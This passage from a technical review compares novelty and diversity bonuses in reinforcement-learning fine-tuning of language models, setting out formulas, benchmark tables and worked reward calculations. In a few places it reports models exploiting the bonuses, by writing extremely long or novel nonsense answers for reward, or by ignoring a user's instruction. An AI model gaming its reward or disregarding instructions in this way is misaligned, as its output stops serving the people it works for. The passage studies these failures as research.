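As a rival, Sun and colleagues reimplemented a method from *Curiosity-driven red-teaming for large language models* by Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024). Hong and colleagues designed it for automated safety testing, where a model has to write test cases that cover many different situations. It gives the whole answer a reward for being unlike other samples:

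$$R' = R - w_1\,\text{SelfBLEU} - w_2\,\text{embedding similarity}$$

where $R$ is the reward model's score. In most of the experiments both weights were 0.5 or both were 1. The method also pays a small reward at each token for *entropy*, which is higher when the model spreads its probabilities more evenly. CD-RLHF pays for individual tokens, while the two similarity terms give no direct indication of which words made an answer different.

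Sun and colleagues compared the methods by sampling ten answers to each of 2,000 prompts per task. The table gives averages over the four models, calculated from their results. The reward scores come from the same reward model that PPO trained against. The scores of different models are not on a common scale, so the last column gives the difference from RLHF.

| Task | Method | Distinct n-grams (higher is more varied) | SelfBLEU (lower is more varied) | Embedding similarity (lower is more varied) | Reward score relative to RLHF |
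|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | SFT | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.55 | −1.32 |
| TL;DR | RLHF | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.71 | 0 |
| TL;DR | Text-similarity rewards | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.73 | −0.06 |
| TL;DR | CD-RLHF | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.69 | +0.06 |
| UltraFeedback | SFT | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.66 | −0.64 |
| UltraFeedback | RLHF | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.76 | 0 |
| UltraFeedback | Text-similarity rewards | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.75 | about 0 |
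| UltraFeedback | CD-RLHF | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.73 | +0.04 |

The best evidence for this view is how consistent these results are. CD-RLHF's outputs were more varied than RLHF's in all 32 comparisons, which covered four models, two tasks and four measures of diversity (the three in the table and EAD). Its reward score was higher than RLHF's in five of the eight combinations of model and task, equal in one, and lower by 0.01 and 0.03 in the other two. The published scores have no error bars, but chance alone is unlikely to produce such a regular pattern.

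The bonus changed wording more than meaning. Distinct n-grams rose by 9% to 40%, while embedding similarity fell by 2% to 6%. On TL;DR, the answers stayed much closer to RLHF's level of variety than to SFT's. Gemma-7B had the smallest gains there. RLHF had cut its distinct n-grams from 0.36 to 0.12, and the bonus raised them to 0.14. On UltraFeedback, three of the four models used more varied wording than their SFT versions, but the SFT versions still varied more in meaning. None of these measures can distinguish useful variety from noise, such as a garbled word in one of the published samples.

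The text-similarity rewards were less reliable. On TL;DR they made answers more alike in meaning than RLHF did for three of the four models, even though those three runs weighted embedding similarity at 0.5, 0.5 and 1. They also cut the smaller Llama's reward score from 1.14 to 0.80. But they did better than CD-RLHF in some settings. For example, the larger Llama reached its highest TL;DR score with them, 3.54 compared with 3.49 for CD-RLHF. Hong and colleagues designed these rewards for another purpose, so the weaker results here are little evidence of how well the rewards work in safety testing.

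CD-RLHF also learned faster. When used to train Gemma-2B on TL;DR, it reached about the same reward score by step 2,500 as the other methods did by the end of training at step 4,640. A bonus that helps the model find good answers sooner could raise quality as well as variety, which would explain why some reward scores went up.

### What people and GPT-4 thought of the answers

For each of 50 prompts per task, GPT-4o compared ten answers from CD-RLHF with ten from RLHF and either chose the more varied set or called them equally varied. On TL;DR, it chose CD-RLHF's set 58% of the time for Gemma-2B and the smaller Llama, 56% for the larger Llama and 46% for Gemma-7B. On UltraFeedback, the average was 62%. Because ties were allowed, the 46% for Gemma-7B does not necessarily mean that GPT-4o chose RLHF's set more often.

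Human annotators compared sets of five answers to 25 prompts per task and favoured CD-RLHF for every model they evaluated. Their instructions were to consider how much the answers differed in structure and how well they rephrased the content. The results therefore support the finding that CD-RLHF makes phrasing more varied, but they do not show that it produces more ideas.

Sun and colleagues also used GPT-4 to check quality. The larger Llama wrote ten answers to each prompt, the reward model picked the best one, and GPT-4 compared the chosen answers across training methods. On TL;DR, CD-RLHF beat SFT by 39 to 11 and RLHF by 27 to 23.

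A fair coin gives at least 27 heads in 50 tosses about one time in three, so this result does not show that CD-RLHF's summaries are better. It does not rule out a moderate loss of quality either, because the data are consistent with GPT-4 preferring CD-RLHF's summaries in anywhere from about 40% to 67% of cases. Choosing the best of ten also favours a more varied model. If two models' answers are equally good on average, the best of ten will usually be better from the model whose answers vary more in quality. The average matters more to most users, because they see only one answer.

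Results are more favourable on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn questions whose answers GPT-4 scores out of 10. Its questions come from outside UltraFeedback, the dataset the models were trained on.

| Model | RLHF | CD-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 5.35 | 5.68 |
| Gemma-7B | 5.75 | 5.96 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3.71 | 4.18 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5.98 | 6.08 |

With the bonus, every model scored higher and its answers were more varied on all four measures. For Gemma-2B and the larger Llama, the whole improvement in score came from the first turn. GPT-4 is not a fully independent judge here, because the preferences in UltraFeedback also came from its ratings.

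In another test, Gemma-7B and the larger Llama each turned 1,817 opening sentences into stories of up to 200 words. The CD-RLHF versions again wrote more varied text than the RLHF versions on all four measures. Sun and colleagues did not report the quality of these stories.

### Which tokens should earn the bonus

CD-RLHF loses little alignment largely because it withholds the bonus from the most probable token. Sun and colleagues varied which tokens could earn the bonus in two sets of experiments with Gemma-2B on TL;DR.

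| Tokens that can earn a bonus | Distinct n-grams | Embedding similarity | Reward score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (RLHF) | 0.21 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| All except the 10 most probable | 0.26 | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| All except the 3 most probable | 0.27 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| All except the most probable | 0.28 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| All tokens | variety similar to the row above | variety similar to the row above | 0.88 |

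Giving every token a bonus lowered the reward score from 0.95 to 0.88, below the 0.90 of plain RLHF, and the answers were no more varied than with the usual rule. Giving the bonus to a random 60% of tokens raised average diversity on TL;DR by about 3%, but that gain disappeared when every token got the bonus. On UltraFeedback, giving the bonus to more tokens also lowered the reward score considerably and left diversity about the same.

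Excluding the ten most probable tokens from the bonus kept most of the added variety, so a large part of the effect came from rewarding fairly unlikely tokens. The forward model may therefore be unnecessary, since a fixed bonus for any token other than the most probable one might also produce more varied text. Pathak and colleagues ruled out a similar explanation in the Doom maze by replacing their bonus with random numbers. Sun and colleagues did not run a test like this, so their results support the complete method but do not show how much of the improvement comes from curiosity.

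They also checked whether changing ordinary training settings could have the same effect as the bonus. Raising β from 0.05 to 0.075 increased variety and lowered the reward score, with or without the bonus. Kirk and colleagues had found the opposite effect on variety, so β's effect probably depends on other details of the training. Raising the sampling temperature during training from 0.8 to 1.0 also increased variety, but by less than raising β did. At each setting, CD-RLHF's answers were more varied than RLHF's, and its reward score was no lower.

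Sun and colleagues are more cautious than this view when they list their limitations. They say that the trade-off between diversity and alignment quality persists, that CD-RLHF generally remains less varied than SFT, and that a better curiosity module would produce bonuses closer in size to the extrinsic reward. In their experiments, CD-RLHF improved the trade-off compared with RLHF, partly because the weight η was small.

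### Tests in fiction and role-play

Two studies from 2026 added novelty rewards in areas where variety matters more than in summaries. Both reward a complete answer for being unlike other answers to the same prompt. Their main reward comes from a language model's comparisons, so they test the general idea of a novelty bonus outside standard RLHF.

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) trains a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to write short stories. The model writes eight stories for each prompt. A frozen copy of the original model compares every pair on criteria such as plot coherence, and each story's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. Training starts with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps until there are 13, so the model cannot spend the whole run exploiting one fixed standard.

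They then tried two additions to this reward. The first was the elliptical bonus of Tuyls and colleagues, which pays for a story whose hidden states point in a direction that the other stories have not covered. The second was a *usefulness bonus*, which measures how much easier the other stories are to predict when the prompt includes this one as an example:

$$u(y_i) = \sum_{j\neq i}\bigl[L(y_j \mid x) - L(y_j \mid x, y_i)\bigr]$$

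Here $L$ is the average negative log-probability per token, so a lower value means the text is easier to predict. A page of nonsense might get a large novelty bonus, but it would do little to help predict the other stories, so it would get little reward for usefulness.

Motwani and colleagues standardised each bonus within the group of eight to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then multiplied it by 0.1. If the judge ranks the eight stories consistently, their win shares have a standard deviation of about 0.33, so each bonus varies about a third as much as the main reward. Standardising also stretches even tiny differences to the same scale, so the bonus does not shrink when the stories become alike.

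The table shows the results on three writing benchmarks with GPT-5.2 as the judge. The win rates are against the untrained model, so 50% means no improvement.

| Reward | FictionBench win rate | Creative Writing v3 win rate | LechMazur score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main reward only | 73.9% | 69.3% | 80.9 |
| With novelty bonus | 60.0% | 48.9% | 82.2 |
| With novelty and usefulness bonuses | 66.0% | 51.1% | 82.3 |

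On both benchmarks that compare stories directly, GPT-5.2 preferred the trained model's stories less often when training included the novelty bonus. On Creative Writing v3, the trained model no longer beat the untrained one. The usefulness bonus reversed part of this decline, which fits the idea that the novelty bonus alone had rewarded some stories for being odd.

The study's results only weakly support its claim that the bonuses sometimes give "strong gains, especially together". The LechMazur score rose by 1.3 points with the novelty bonus and by 1.4 with both bonuses. A simpler version of the method, which used pairwise comparisons on all the criteria from the start and had no bonus, reached 82.0. The LechMazur benchmark scores each story on 18 criteria, ten of which concern how well it works in elements that the prompt requires, so a story could score well on it and still lose a direct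 comparison.

Some of the fall may be ordinary variation between runs. When Motwani and colleagues shuffled the order of the 13 criteria, the win rate on Creative Writing v3 ranged from 51.4% to 72.1% without a bonus. On FictionBench, however, the three shuffled runs stayed between 73.9% and 81.0%, well above the 60.0% with the novelty bonus. The comparison measures only the quality of the stories, so it does not show how much variety the bonus added.

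Cao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation*, measured both variety and alignment. Their method, PPR-GDE, trains small Qwen models to answer in character, for example as the poet Li Bai. A language model compares each pair of answers twice, with the order swapped, to cancel any preference for whichever answer comes first. An answer counts in training only if the two verdicts agree. The winner gets a positive reward, which is larger for short answers, and the loser gets a negative one.

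To this PPR-GDE adds a diversity reward based on $d_i$, the distance between an answer's sentence embedding and the average embedding of its group:

$$D_i = \frac{d_i - d_{\min}}{d_{\max} - d_{\min}}$$

If the distances in a group of four are 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.30, the answers receive 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 1. PPR-GDE gives no diversity reward when the largest and smallest distances differ by less than a threshold, so it does not magnify trivial differences. A losing answer can still receive the diversity reward, which offsets some of its penalty.

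The clearest test of this reward compares training with and without it on the 3-billion-parameter model. A third version keeps the diversity reward but has the judge score each answer separately instead of comparing pairs. A language model gave the three quality scores, each from 0 to 5. The last column shows the number of groups of answers with similar meanings.

| Training | Role style | Role knowledge | General answer quality | Clusters of meaning |
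|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise judging, no diversity reward | 4.97 | 4.90 | 2.81 | 1.84 |
| Pairwise judging and diversity reward | 4.99 | 4.93 | 2.60 | 2.27 |
| Separate scores and diversity reward | 4.22 | 4.32 | 2.72 | 7.67 |

The diversity reward raised the number of clusters by 23%, and the model stayed in character just as well. But general answer quality fell by 0.21 points. For this score, the judge ignores style and considers whether the content is reasonable and consistent with the facts. Training had already reduced both quality and the number of clusters before the diversity reward was added, since the untrained model scored 3.11 for quality and produced 3.28 clusters.

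The third version produced by far the most clusters but was much worse at staying in character. Cao and colleagues conclude that the diversity reward can dominate training when the quality signal is too weak to counter it. Sun and colleagues found a related problem when they applied the curiosity bonus to every token, although in their case the extra bonuses did not increase variety.

Cao and colleagues also varied the weight of the diversity reward from 0 to 1. The number of clusters rose steadily and role style hardly changed, but the accuracy of the content suffered. Someone who looked only at role style would miss this loss and conclude that the added variety did no harm. The difference is not surprising, because the judge that supplied the training reward also assessed whether answers fitted the character.

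Cao and colleagues call the fall in general answer quality a real trade-off and suggest that it is inherent in training for open-ended tasks, which is a strong conclusion to draw from a difference of 0.21 points on one model. In their broader comparison with GRPO, which also changes how the judge scores answers, PPR-GDE had higher general answer quality on two models and lower on the third. CD-RLHF also improved on MT-Bench, which includes questions about science and the humanities, so a novelty bonus does not always make the content of answers worse.

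## Second view: reward novelty only in good answers, or only in a separate model

The novelty rewards for fiction and role-play could go to weak answers as well as good ones. On the second view, novelty is worth rewarding, and the problem is where developers apply the reward. Several methods therefore use *gating*, which gives the novelty bonus only to answers that first pass a test of quality or correctness. A more drastic method gives the bonus only to a separate model that nobody deploys.

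Most of the evidence comes from mathematics with verifiable rewards, where a program does the gating by checking the final answer.

### Why wrong answers should earn nothing

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, tested whether it matters which answers get a novelty bonus. Their method, DIVER, adds a bonus for differing from the other answers in a GRPO group. They tried giving it to correct answers only, wrong answers only, all answers, and all answers with a length penalty. Whenever wrong answers could get the bonus without the length penalty, the model began to write extremely long answers and test accuracy fell sharply. A long answer has more room for wording that no other answer contains. The length penalty stopped the growth, but accuracy stayed poor. The model did well only when the bonus was limited to correct answers.

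GRPO makes a novelty bonus that also rewards wrong answers especially harmful on hard problems. If every answer in a group is wrong, the rewards differ only in the bonus, so training makes the most novel wrong answer more likely. A novel answer is also much easier to produce than a correct one.

DIVER measures novelty in two ways. *Textual diversity* is one minus the average overlap in wording between an answer and each of the others. *Equational diversity* is the share of an answer's formulas that appear in no other answer, so an answer with five formulas, two of them unique, gets 0.4. The reward is then

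$$r' = \begin{cases} r + \lambda\,\min(d,\sigma) & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ r & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $r$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $d$ is the diversity and σ is an upper limit. The limit stops the model from gaining much by pushing diversity to extremes, and Hu and colleagues gradually reduce the weight λ during training. They also claim that the bonus leaves the optimal policy unchanged, an argument that rests on the theory of reward shaping.

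### One bonus, worked through

DIVER compares an answer only with others from the same group. Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *ExTra*, also compare it with the model's earlier successes. For each problem, ExTra remembers the six most recent correct answers. A small embedding network turns these, the new answer and the rest of its group into vectors. The bonus is one minus the highest similarity between the new answer's vector $z$ and any other vector $z'$:

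$$i(y) = \begin{cases} 1 - \max_{z'} \cos(z, z') & \text{if } y \text{ is correct} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose two of the six answers in a group are correct. The first uses a familiar method, and its highest similarity to the six remembered answers is 0.95. If no other answer in its group is more similar, its bonus is 1 − 0.95 = 0.05. The second uses a different method, and its highest similarity is 0.60, so its bonus is 0.40.

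GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, here 1/3, and divides by the standard deviation, here about 0.47. ExTra adds the bonus after this step, with a weight γ of 1:

| Answer | Highest similarity | GRPO's standardised reward | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, familiar | 0.95 | 1.41 | 0.05 | 1.46 |
| Correct, unusual | 0.60 | 1.41 | 0.40 | 1.81 |
| Wrong, very unusual | 0.30 | −0.71 | 0 | −0.71 |

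Training reinforces the unusual solution more than the familiar one and discourages the wrong answer as strongly as it would without a bonus.

The order of the steps matters most on easy problems. If all six answers are correct, GRPO's standardised rewards are all zero, so the model learns only from ExTra's small bonuses. DIVER adds its bonus before GRPO standardises the rewards. In a group where every answer is correct, the rewards then differ only by λ times the diversity, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels λ. According to DIVER's published formulas, reducing λ therefore has no effect on these groups, and GRPO treats correct answers with below-average diversity as failures. ExTra never gives a correct answer a negative bonus.

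Even with a gate, a large bonus isn't safe. When Hu and colleagues raised γ from 1 to 5, the accuracy of single answers fell from 52.0% to 41.6%, well below plain GRPO's 47.1%. A possible reason is that the gate checks whether each answer is correct, but not how reliable the method behind it is. Suppose a routine method is right 90% of the time and has a novelty of 0.05, while an unusual one is right 50% of the time and has a novelty of 0.40. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 plus γ times its novelty, then with γ at 1 the routine method earns 0.95 on average and the unusual one 0.70. With γ at 5, they earn 1.13 and 1.50, so the model gets more reward from the unusual method even though it fails half the time and only correct answers are rewarded. ExTra standardises its rewards, which complicates the calculation but doesn't remove this incentive.

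ExTra has a second component for problems on which every answer in a group is wrong. It picks the partial solution that the model wrote with the least uncertainty and has the model continue it in a later batch. This component alone raised single-answer accuracy by 0.9 points and lowered pass@16 by 1.2. The novelty bonus alone raised both by about 4 points, so most of ExTra's improvement in single-answer accuracy came from the bonus.

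The kind of novelty also mattered. When Hu and colleagues kept the second component but replaced the embedding bonus with one for unusual four-word sequences, pass@16 fell from 73.2% to 68.2%, while single-answer accuracy fell by only 1 point. A bonus for wording also rewards paraphrases. The embedding bonus, however, added about 200 seconds to each training step.

### Surprise and counts behind a gate

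Another way to measure novelty is to ask how unlikely an answer was before reinforcement learning began. Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, use a frozen copy of the SFT model for this. They find the 100 tokens of an answer to which the frozen model gave the lowest probabilities, and average $-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$ over them to get a score $s$. Averaging over the whole answer would hide the differences, because the answers run to about 25,000 tokens and most of those are predictable. The reward for a correct answer is

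$$R' = R + 0.1\;\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sigma},\,-2,\,2\right)$$

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of $s$ among the correct answers to that problem. A correct answer can therefore gain or lose at most 0.2, and a wrong answer gets neither bonus nor penalty.

The standard of novelty stays fixed during training because the reference model is frozen. If the probabilities came from the current model instead, an answer would stop counting as novel once the model had learned to write it. But in RLHF, a bonus based on the reference model would work against the KL penalty.

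Maniparambil and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model only on logic puzzles and then tested it on mathematics. They compared the bonus with plain GSPO, a relative of GRPO that they found more stable on very long answers, and used a classifier to label each part of the model's reasoning. Plain GSPO cut the number of tentative hypotheses per answer from 2.0 to 0.6 and the number of abandoned approaches from 0.41 to 0.08. The bonus restored the number of abandoned approaches completely and the number of tentative hypotheses to about 60% of its earlier level.

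They suggest that this willingness to change course explains the improvement in mathematics. The direct evidence is thin. On the 16 problems that only the model with the bonus solved, the relevant patterns of reasoning appeared in 3 of its 24 successful attempts and 8 of its 488 failures. The patterns were more common in successes, but most successes did not contain them.

The bonus had mixed effects on the puzzles themselves. At the checkpoint used for the mathematics results, accuracy was higher than with plain GSPO on Pattern (66.7% vs. 53.5%) but lower on Bridges (46.0% vs. 79.5%). A preference for unusual solutions may reduce accuracy most where one standard method works nearly every time.

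*Counting by tossing coins.* In *Count Counts*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) use the oldest exploration bonus, which is based on counts, and estimate how often the model has written something similar before. Each time the model reaches a piece of text, they toss 20 coins, record heads as 1 and tails as −1, and train a network to predict the results. The tosses are random, so the network's best prediction for each coin is the average of the tosses it has seen for that text. After one visit, each average is 1 or −1, so its square is 1. After $n$ visits, the expected square is $1/n$, because heads and tails partly cancel out. The mean square of the network's 20 outputs therefore estimates $1/n$. Similar texts share their counts because the network gives them similar outputs.

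Their method, MERCI, doesn't use a strict gate. It first filters the tokens that contribute to the bonus in three stages:

1. It keeps the 30% of tokens in each answer with the highest novelty.
2. It drops isolated tokens and keeps only runs of neighbouring ones.
3. It removes material that does not help solve the problem, such as repetition, needless computer code and rare characters.

MERCI then limits the effect of the bonus on GRPO's standardised reward. The bonus can raise a correct answer's reward by at most half and shrink a wrong answer's penalty by at most half. In the earlier group of six, an unusual wrong answer could improve from −0.71 to −0.35 but could never be reinforced. If every answer in a group is right or every answer is wrong, the standardised rewards are zero, so the limits are zero too. MERCI's bonus therefore has no effect on the easy problems where ExTra's bonus has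 the most influence.

Without the third filter, MERCI did worse than plain GRPO, with single-answer accuracy of 38.9% compared with 40.5%. Before filtering, many of the most "novel" passages were Python code, which the model could not run.

*CDE* (Dai, Song and colleagues, 2026) rewards *perplexity*, which is high when the model assigned its own answer a low probability. It adds a second bonus for disagreement among several estimates of the expected reward. According to the paper's analysis, the perplexity bonus penalises confident errors and encourages variety among correct answers. On AIME problems, CDE scored about 3 points higher than standard training with GRPO or PPO.

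### How much the gated bonuses gained

The table gives results for the four methods that use a gate or a limit. "Several answers" means pass@k. The ExTra results are for the version with only the novelty bonus.

| Method | Baseline | Test | One answer | Several answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIVER, both measures | GRPO with a looser limit on updates | Six mathematics benchmarks | 40.7% → 43.1% | not averaged |
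| ExTra, bonus only | GRPO | Six mathematics benchmarks | 47.1% → 51.1% | 66.4% → 70.6% (*k* = 16) |
| Frozen-reference bonus | GSPO | OlymMATH-Hard | 2.8% → 3.2% | 29.0% → 36.0% (*k* = 32) |
| MERCI | GRPO | Six mathematics benchmarks | 40.5% → 42.2% | 65.8% → 67.4% (*k* = 8 to 256) |

All four methods improved the single answer, and they also improved the set of answers wherever the table has a figure for it. So when a program can check the result, a gated bonus need not lower accuracy to increase variety. The table does not show which method is best, because the models, training data and benchmarks differ.

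Some of the gains amount to very few problems. DIVER's largest lead over a rival exploration method was 6.7 points in pass@32 on the 2025 AIME, which is two problems out of 30. The score of 36.0% on OlymMATH-Hard, which has 100 problems, comes from the checkpoint where the model with the bonus did best on mathematics, which may inflate the score. The same model scored 2 points lower than plain GSPO in pass@32 on the easier OlymMATH set.

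MERCI's bonus recovered only part of the variety lost under GRPO training on Spider, a set of questions that require SQL queries. The original Llama 3.1 model solved 94.6% of questions within 16 attempts. GRPO reduced this to 82.9%, and adding MERCI raised it to 85.6%, recovering less than a quarter of the loss, though the bonus also raised the accuracy of a single answer from 74.7% to 78.0%.

### Keeping the bonus out of the final model

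A gate restricts which answers earn the bonus, but the bonus still changes the model that people will use. Punjwani and Goldblum (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, argue that this is the mistake. A mathematics reward tests only a narrow part of what a model knows. If exploration damages the model's knowledge of history, its mathematics score doesn't change, so the reward does nothing to correct the damage.

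Their method, *Exploration-Distillation*, divides the work between two copies of the same model:

1. The *explorer* learns with a novelty bonus for 200 steps.
2. A filter keeps the explorer's answers that are correct, finish within the length limit and contain no repetitive loops. It selects the shortest remaining answer to each problem, up to 500 in total.
3. The *student*, which starts from the original model, learns to imitate these answers through supervised fine-tuning.
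4. The student then trains for 100 steps with a reward for correctness alone.

Both copies use DAPO for reinforcement learning. DAPO is a variant of GRPO that keeps sampling until a group contains both right and wrong answers, and that lets the probabilities of unlikely tokens rise faster. The explorer's bonus comes from random network distillation, applied to the language model's hidden states at three of its layers. The explorer's reward is

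$$r = r_{\text{correct}} + \lambda\, r_{\text{novelty}}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{correct}] + r_{\text{length}}$$

where $r_{\text{correct}}$ is 1 or −1, the indicator $\mathbf{1}[\text{correct}]$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and $r_{\text{length}}$ is a penalty for answers close to the length limit. So even the explorer has a gate. When Punjwani and Goldblum paid the bonus to every answer, training became unstable because the model could earn more by writing novel nonsense.

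They tested the method on three small models. Each cell below gives the accuracy of one answer and then pass@64, averaged over five mathematics benchmarks. Every trained model had a budget of 300 reinforcement-learning steps, except those in the fourth row.

| Training | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 4B | Ministral 3 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.4 / 73.8 | 61.1 / 79.9 | 28.0 / 56.5 |
| DAPO | 45.6 / 74.6 | 62.6 / 81.1 | 29.6 / 60.1 |
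| DAPO with the bonus added directly | 45.1 / 74.4 | 62.2 / 80.8 | 29.2 / 59.2 |
| DAPO for four times as long | 47.3 / 76.2 | 63.6 / 82.8 | 30.9 / 62.4 |
| Exploration-Distillation, one round | 48.9 / 77.8 | 64.7 / 84.5 | 32.2 / 64.6 |
| Exploration-Distillation, several rounds | 51.8 / 83.0 | 66.5 / 87.6 | 34.8 / 72.6 |

Adding the bonus directly to DAPO lowered all three models' scores, but by less than 1 point each. One round of Exploration-Distillation beat DAPO even when DAPO trained four times as long. Repeating the cycle, starting from the latest student, improved results further, especially pass@64.

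Outside mathematics, Punjwani and Goldblum tested knowledge with MMLU-Pro, MMLU-Redux and GPQA-Diamond, logic with ZebraLogic, and instruction following with IFEval. The model with the bonus added directly scored below the untrained model on these benchmarks, even though its mathematics had improved. The student avoided this loss. Punjwani and Goldblum call the drops modest and suspect longer training runs would cause larger ones, which nobody has tested here. With the bonus, the explorers' written reasoning also tended to support their final answers less well.

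DIVER's bonus was also gated and went directly to the final model, but average accuracy on ARC-Challenge, GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro rose to 58.8%, compared with 55.2% for GRPO. The starting models may explain why these results differ from Punjwani and Goldblum's. DIVER started with a model specialised in mathematics, which averaged only 27.3% on the three benchmarks and so had little general ability to lose. Punjwani and Goldblum started with models already trained to answer a wide range of questions. The choice of bonus may also matter. Punjwani and Goldblum tested the elliptical bonus of Tuyls and colleagues only in an explorer, so their evidence of harm from a direct bonus is limited to random network distillation. It does not contradict the gains that ExTra and MERCI reported with other bonuses.

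The explorers show that limiting the bonus to correct answers does not keep a model accurate. On AIME problems, the 1.7-billion-parameter model averaged 8.5 different final answers per problem after plain DAPO. An explorer with λ at 0.5 averaged 12.6, and one with λ at 2 averaged 23.6. Each problem has only one right answer, so nearly all the extra answers were wrong, even though wrong answers never earned the bonus. This fits the earlier calculation, in which a large weight made an unreliable method worth choosing.

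The students did not copy this behaviour. With λ at 2, the explorer's student gave only 7.9 different final answers, fewer than plain DAPO, so an extreme explorer doesn't produce a more varied student. With λ at 0.5, the student gave 9.9, and the model trained directly with the bonus at the same weight gave 9.4. The 9.4 is puzzling because the explorer that gave 12.6 had the same reward and differed only in the number of training steps.

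Filtering and further training were both necessary. On the 2024 AIME, the complete method scored 52.8% and plain DAPO scored 50.1%. A student that learned from unfiltered answers before DAPO training scored 49.8%, as did one that learned from filtered answers but had no further training. Filtering for correctness alone was not enough. With three explorers, keeping every correct answer gave an average of 48.95%, no better than using one explorer. Selecting short, complete answers without loops raised the average to 49.47%.

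These results don't show how much of the student's improvement comes from novelty. Imitating short correct solutions could help even if the teacher had trained without a bonus. The bonus weights in Punjwani and Goldblum's tables start at 0.25, so the tables don't include a student whose teacher had no bonus. The student did use more varied methods, according to a classifier that groups solutions by approach. The number of groups divided by the number of answers rose from 0.096 after DAPO to 0.143 after several rounds of Exploration-Distillation.

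### When the gate is a reward model

No program can check whether a letter of condolence is right, so in RLHF the obvious way to decide which answers qualify for the bonus is to use the reward model. Developers would then have to choose a minimum score. A fixed minimum makes little sense, because the Bradley–Terry model determines only the differences between scores for answers to the same prompt. A relative rule, such as giving the bonus to the better half of a group of answers to the same prompt, would reward bad answers whenever the whole group is bad.

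A reward model also makes mistakes, and probably makes more of them on the unfamiliar answers that a novelty bonus favours. Suppose 90% of ordinary answers are good, and the reward model admits 95% of the good ones and 5% of the bad ones. More than 99% of the answers that pass are good. Now suppose only 30% of unusual answers are good, and the reward model still admits 95% of the good ones but admits 20% of the bad ones because it has seen little like them. About a third of the unusual answers that pass are bad, and unusual answers earn the largest bonuses. With an exact check, a model could still pad a correct answer with random text to make it look novel, but at least the final answer would be right.

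Exploration-Distillation might handle this problem better. Its filter passes on at most 500 answers per round, few enough for people to read, whereas a gate inside reinforcement learning has to screen thousands. But the student's last stage would be harder to carry over to RLHF. In mathematics, two correct solutions earn the same reward, so the student has no reason to drop either. A reward model would score them differently, and at the optimum of RLHF even a small gap can make one answer many times more likely than the other. Developers could use the student as the new reference model before this last stage, so that the KL penalty would keep it close to the more varied answers it had just learned. Punjwani and Goldblum tested only mathematics, so both ideas remain untried.

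Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, avoid choosing a threshold by multiplying quality and diversity:

$$r' = r \times d$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score and $d$, between 0 and 1, is the share of the other answers in the group that a classifier judges to differ in meaning. If two of four jokes about programming use the same pun, each of those two has a diversity of 2/3, and each of the other jokes has a diversity of 1. When the reward is a verifiable 0 or 1, multiplying it by $d$ means a wrong answer gets zero reward, however unusual it is. With a reward model, diversity adds more to the reward of answers with higher scores.

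Their method, DARLING, provides some of the best evidence for gating outside mathematics. Li and colleagues trained two Llama models on 10,000 prompts from real conversations, using a reward model's scores. GPT-4o judged AlpacaEval, which covers general instructions, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged the creative writing in EQ-Bench. The last column gives the number of different answers per prompt on NoveltyBench.

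| Model | Training | AlpacaEval win rate | EQ-Bench rating | Different answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Before training | 31.9% | 636 | 5.28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GRPO | 48.7% | 659 | 2.08 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | DARLING | 55.2% | 905 | 5.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Before training | 44.6% | 737 | 2.95 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | GRPO | 73.3% | 1,261 | 2.31 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | DARLING | 80.4% | 1,531 | 4.26 |

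GRPO removed more than half of the smaller model's variety, while DARLING kept all of it and produced answers that the judges preferred. The judges were separate from the reward model used in training, so DARLING did not simply learn to exploit it. The measure of diversity is less independent, because Li and colleagues trained their classifier on the same human judgements as the one NoveltyBench uses to count distinct answers. DARLING therefore optimised something close to its own test. DARLING also omits GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so the diversity reward is not the only difference between the two methods.

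Another weakness of multiplication is that the strictness of DARLING's gate depends on where the reward model puts zero. Say a joke with a familiar pun scores 4 and has a diversity of 2/3, while an unusual joke scores 2 and has a diversity of 1. The familiar joke earns 2.67 and the unusual one 2. Adding 10 points to every score wouldn't change the preferences that the Bradley–Terry model predicts, but the familiar joke would then earn 9.33 and the unusual one 12. When scores are negative, multiplication favors repetition. An answer that scores −3 stays at −3 if its diversity is 1 but rises to −2 if its diversity is 2/3, so the model earns more by repeating its bad answers.

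The judges' preferences can hide a failure to follow instructions, as one published example shows. The user asks for one shop that sells leather wallets and says they do not want to hear the reasoning. Before training, the larger Llama followed this instruction and answered "Amazon" four times. After DARLING, its suggestions were more varied (Fossil, Coach and, twice, Bellroy), but each came with a long list of reasons.

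## Third view: treat novelty as a warning and penalise it

A reward model is least reliable on answers unlike those it learned from, so it is poorly suited to deciding which novel answers should get a bonus. The third view is that unfamiliar answers should therefore lose points instead. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) builds such a penalty, called *caution*, from the same kind of prediction error that curiosity bonuses reward. The paper uses it to choose among answers that a trained language model has already written, not to train the model.

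### Why the highest score is often a mistake

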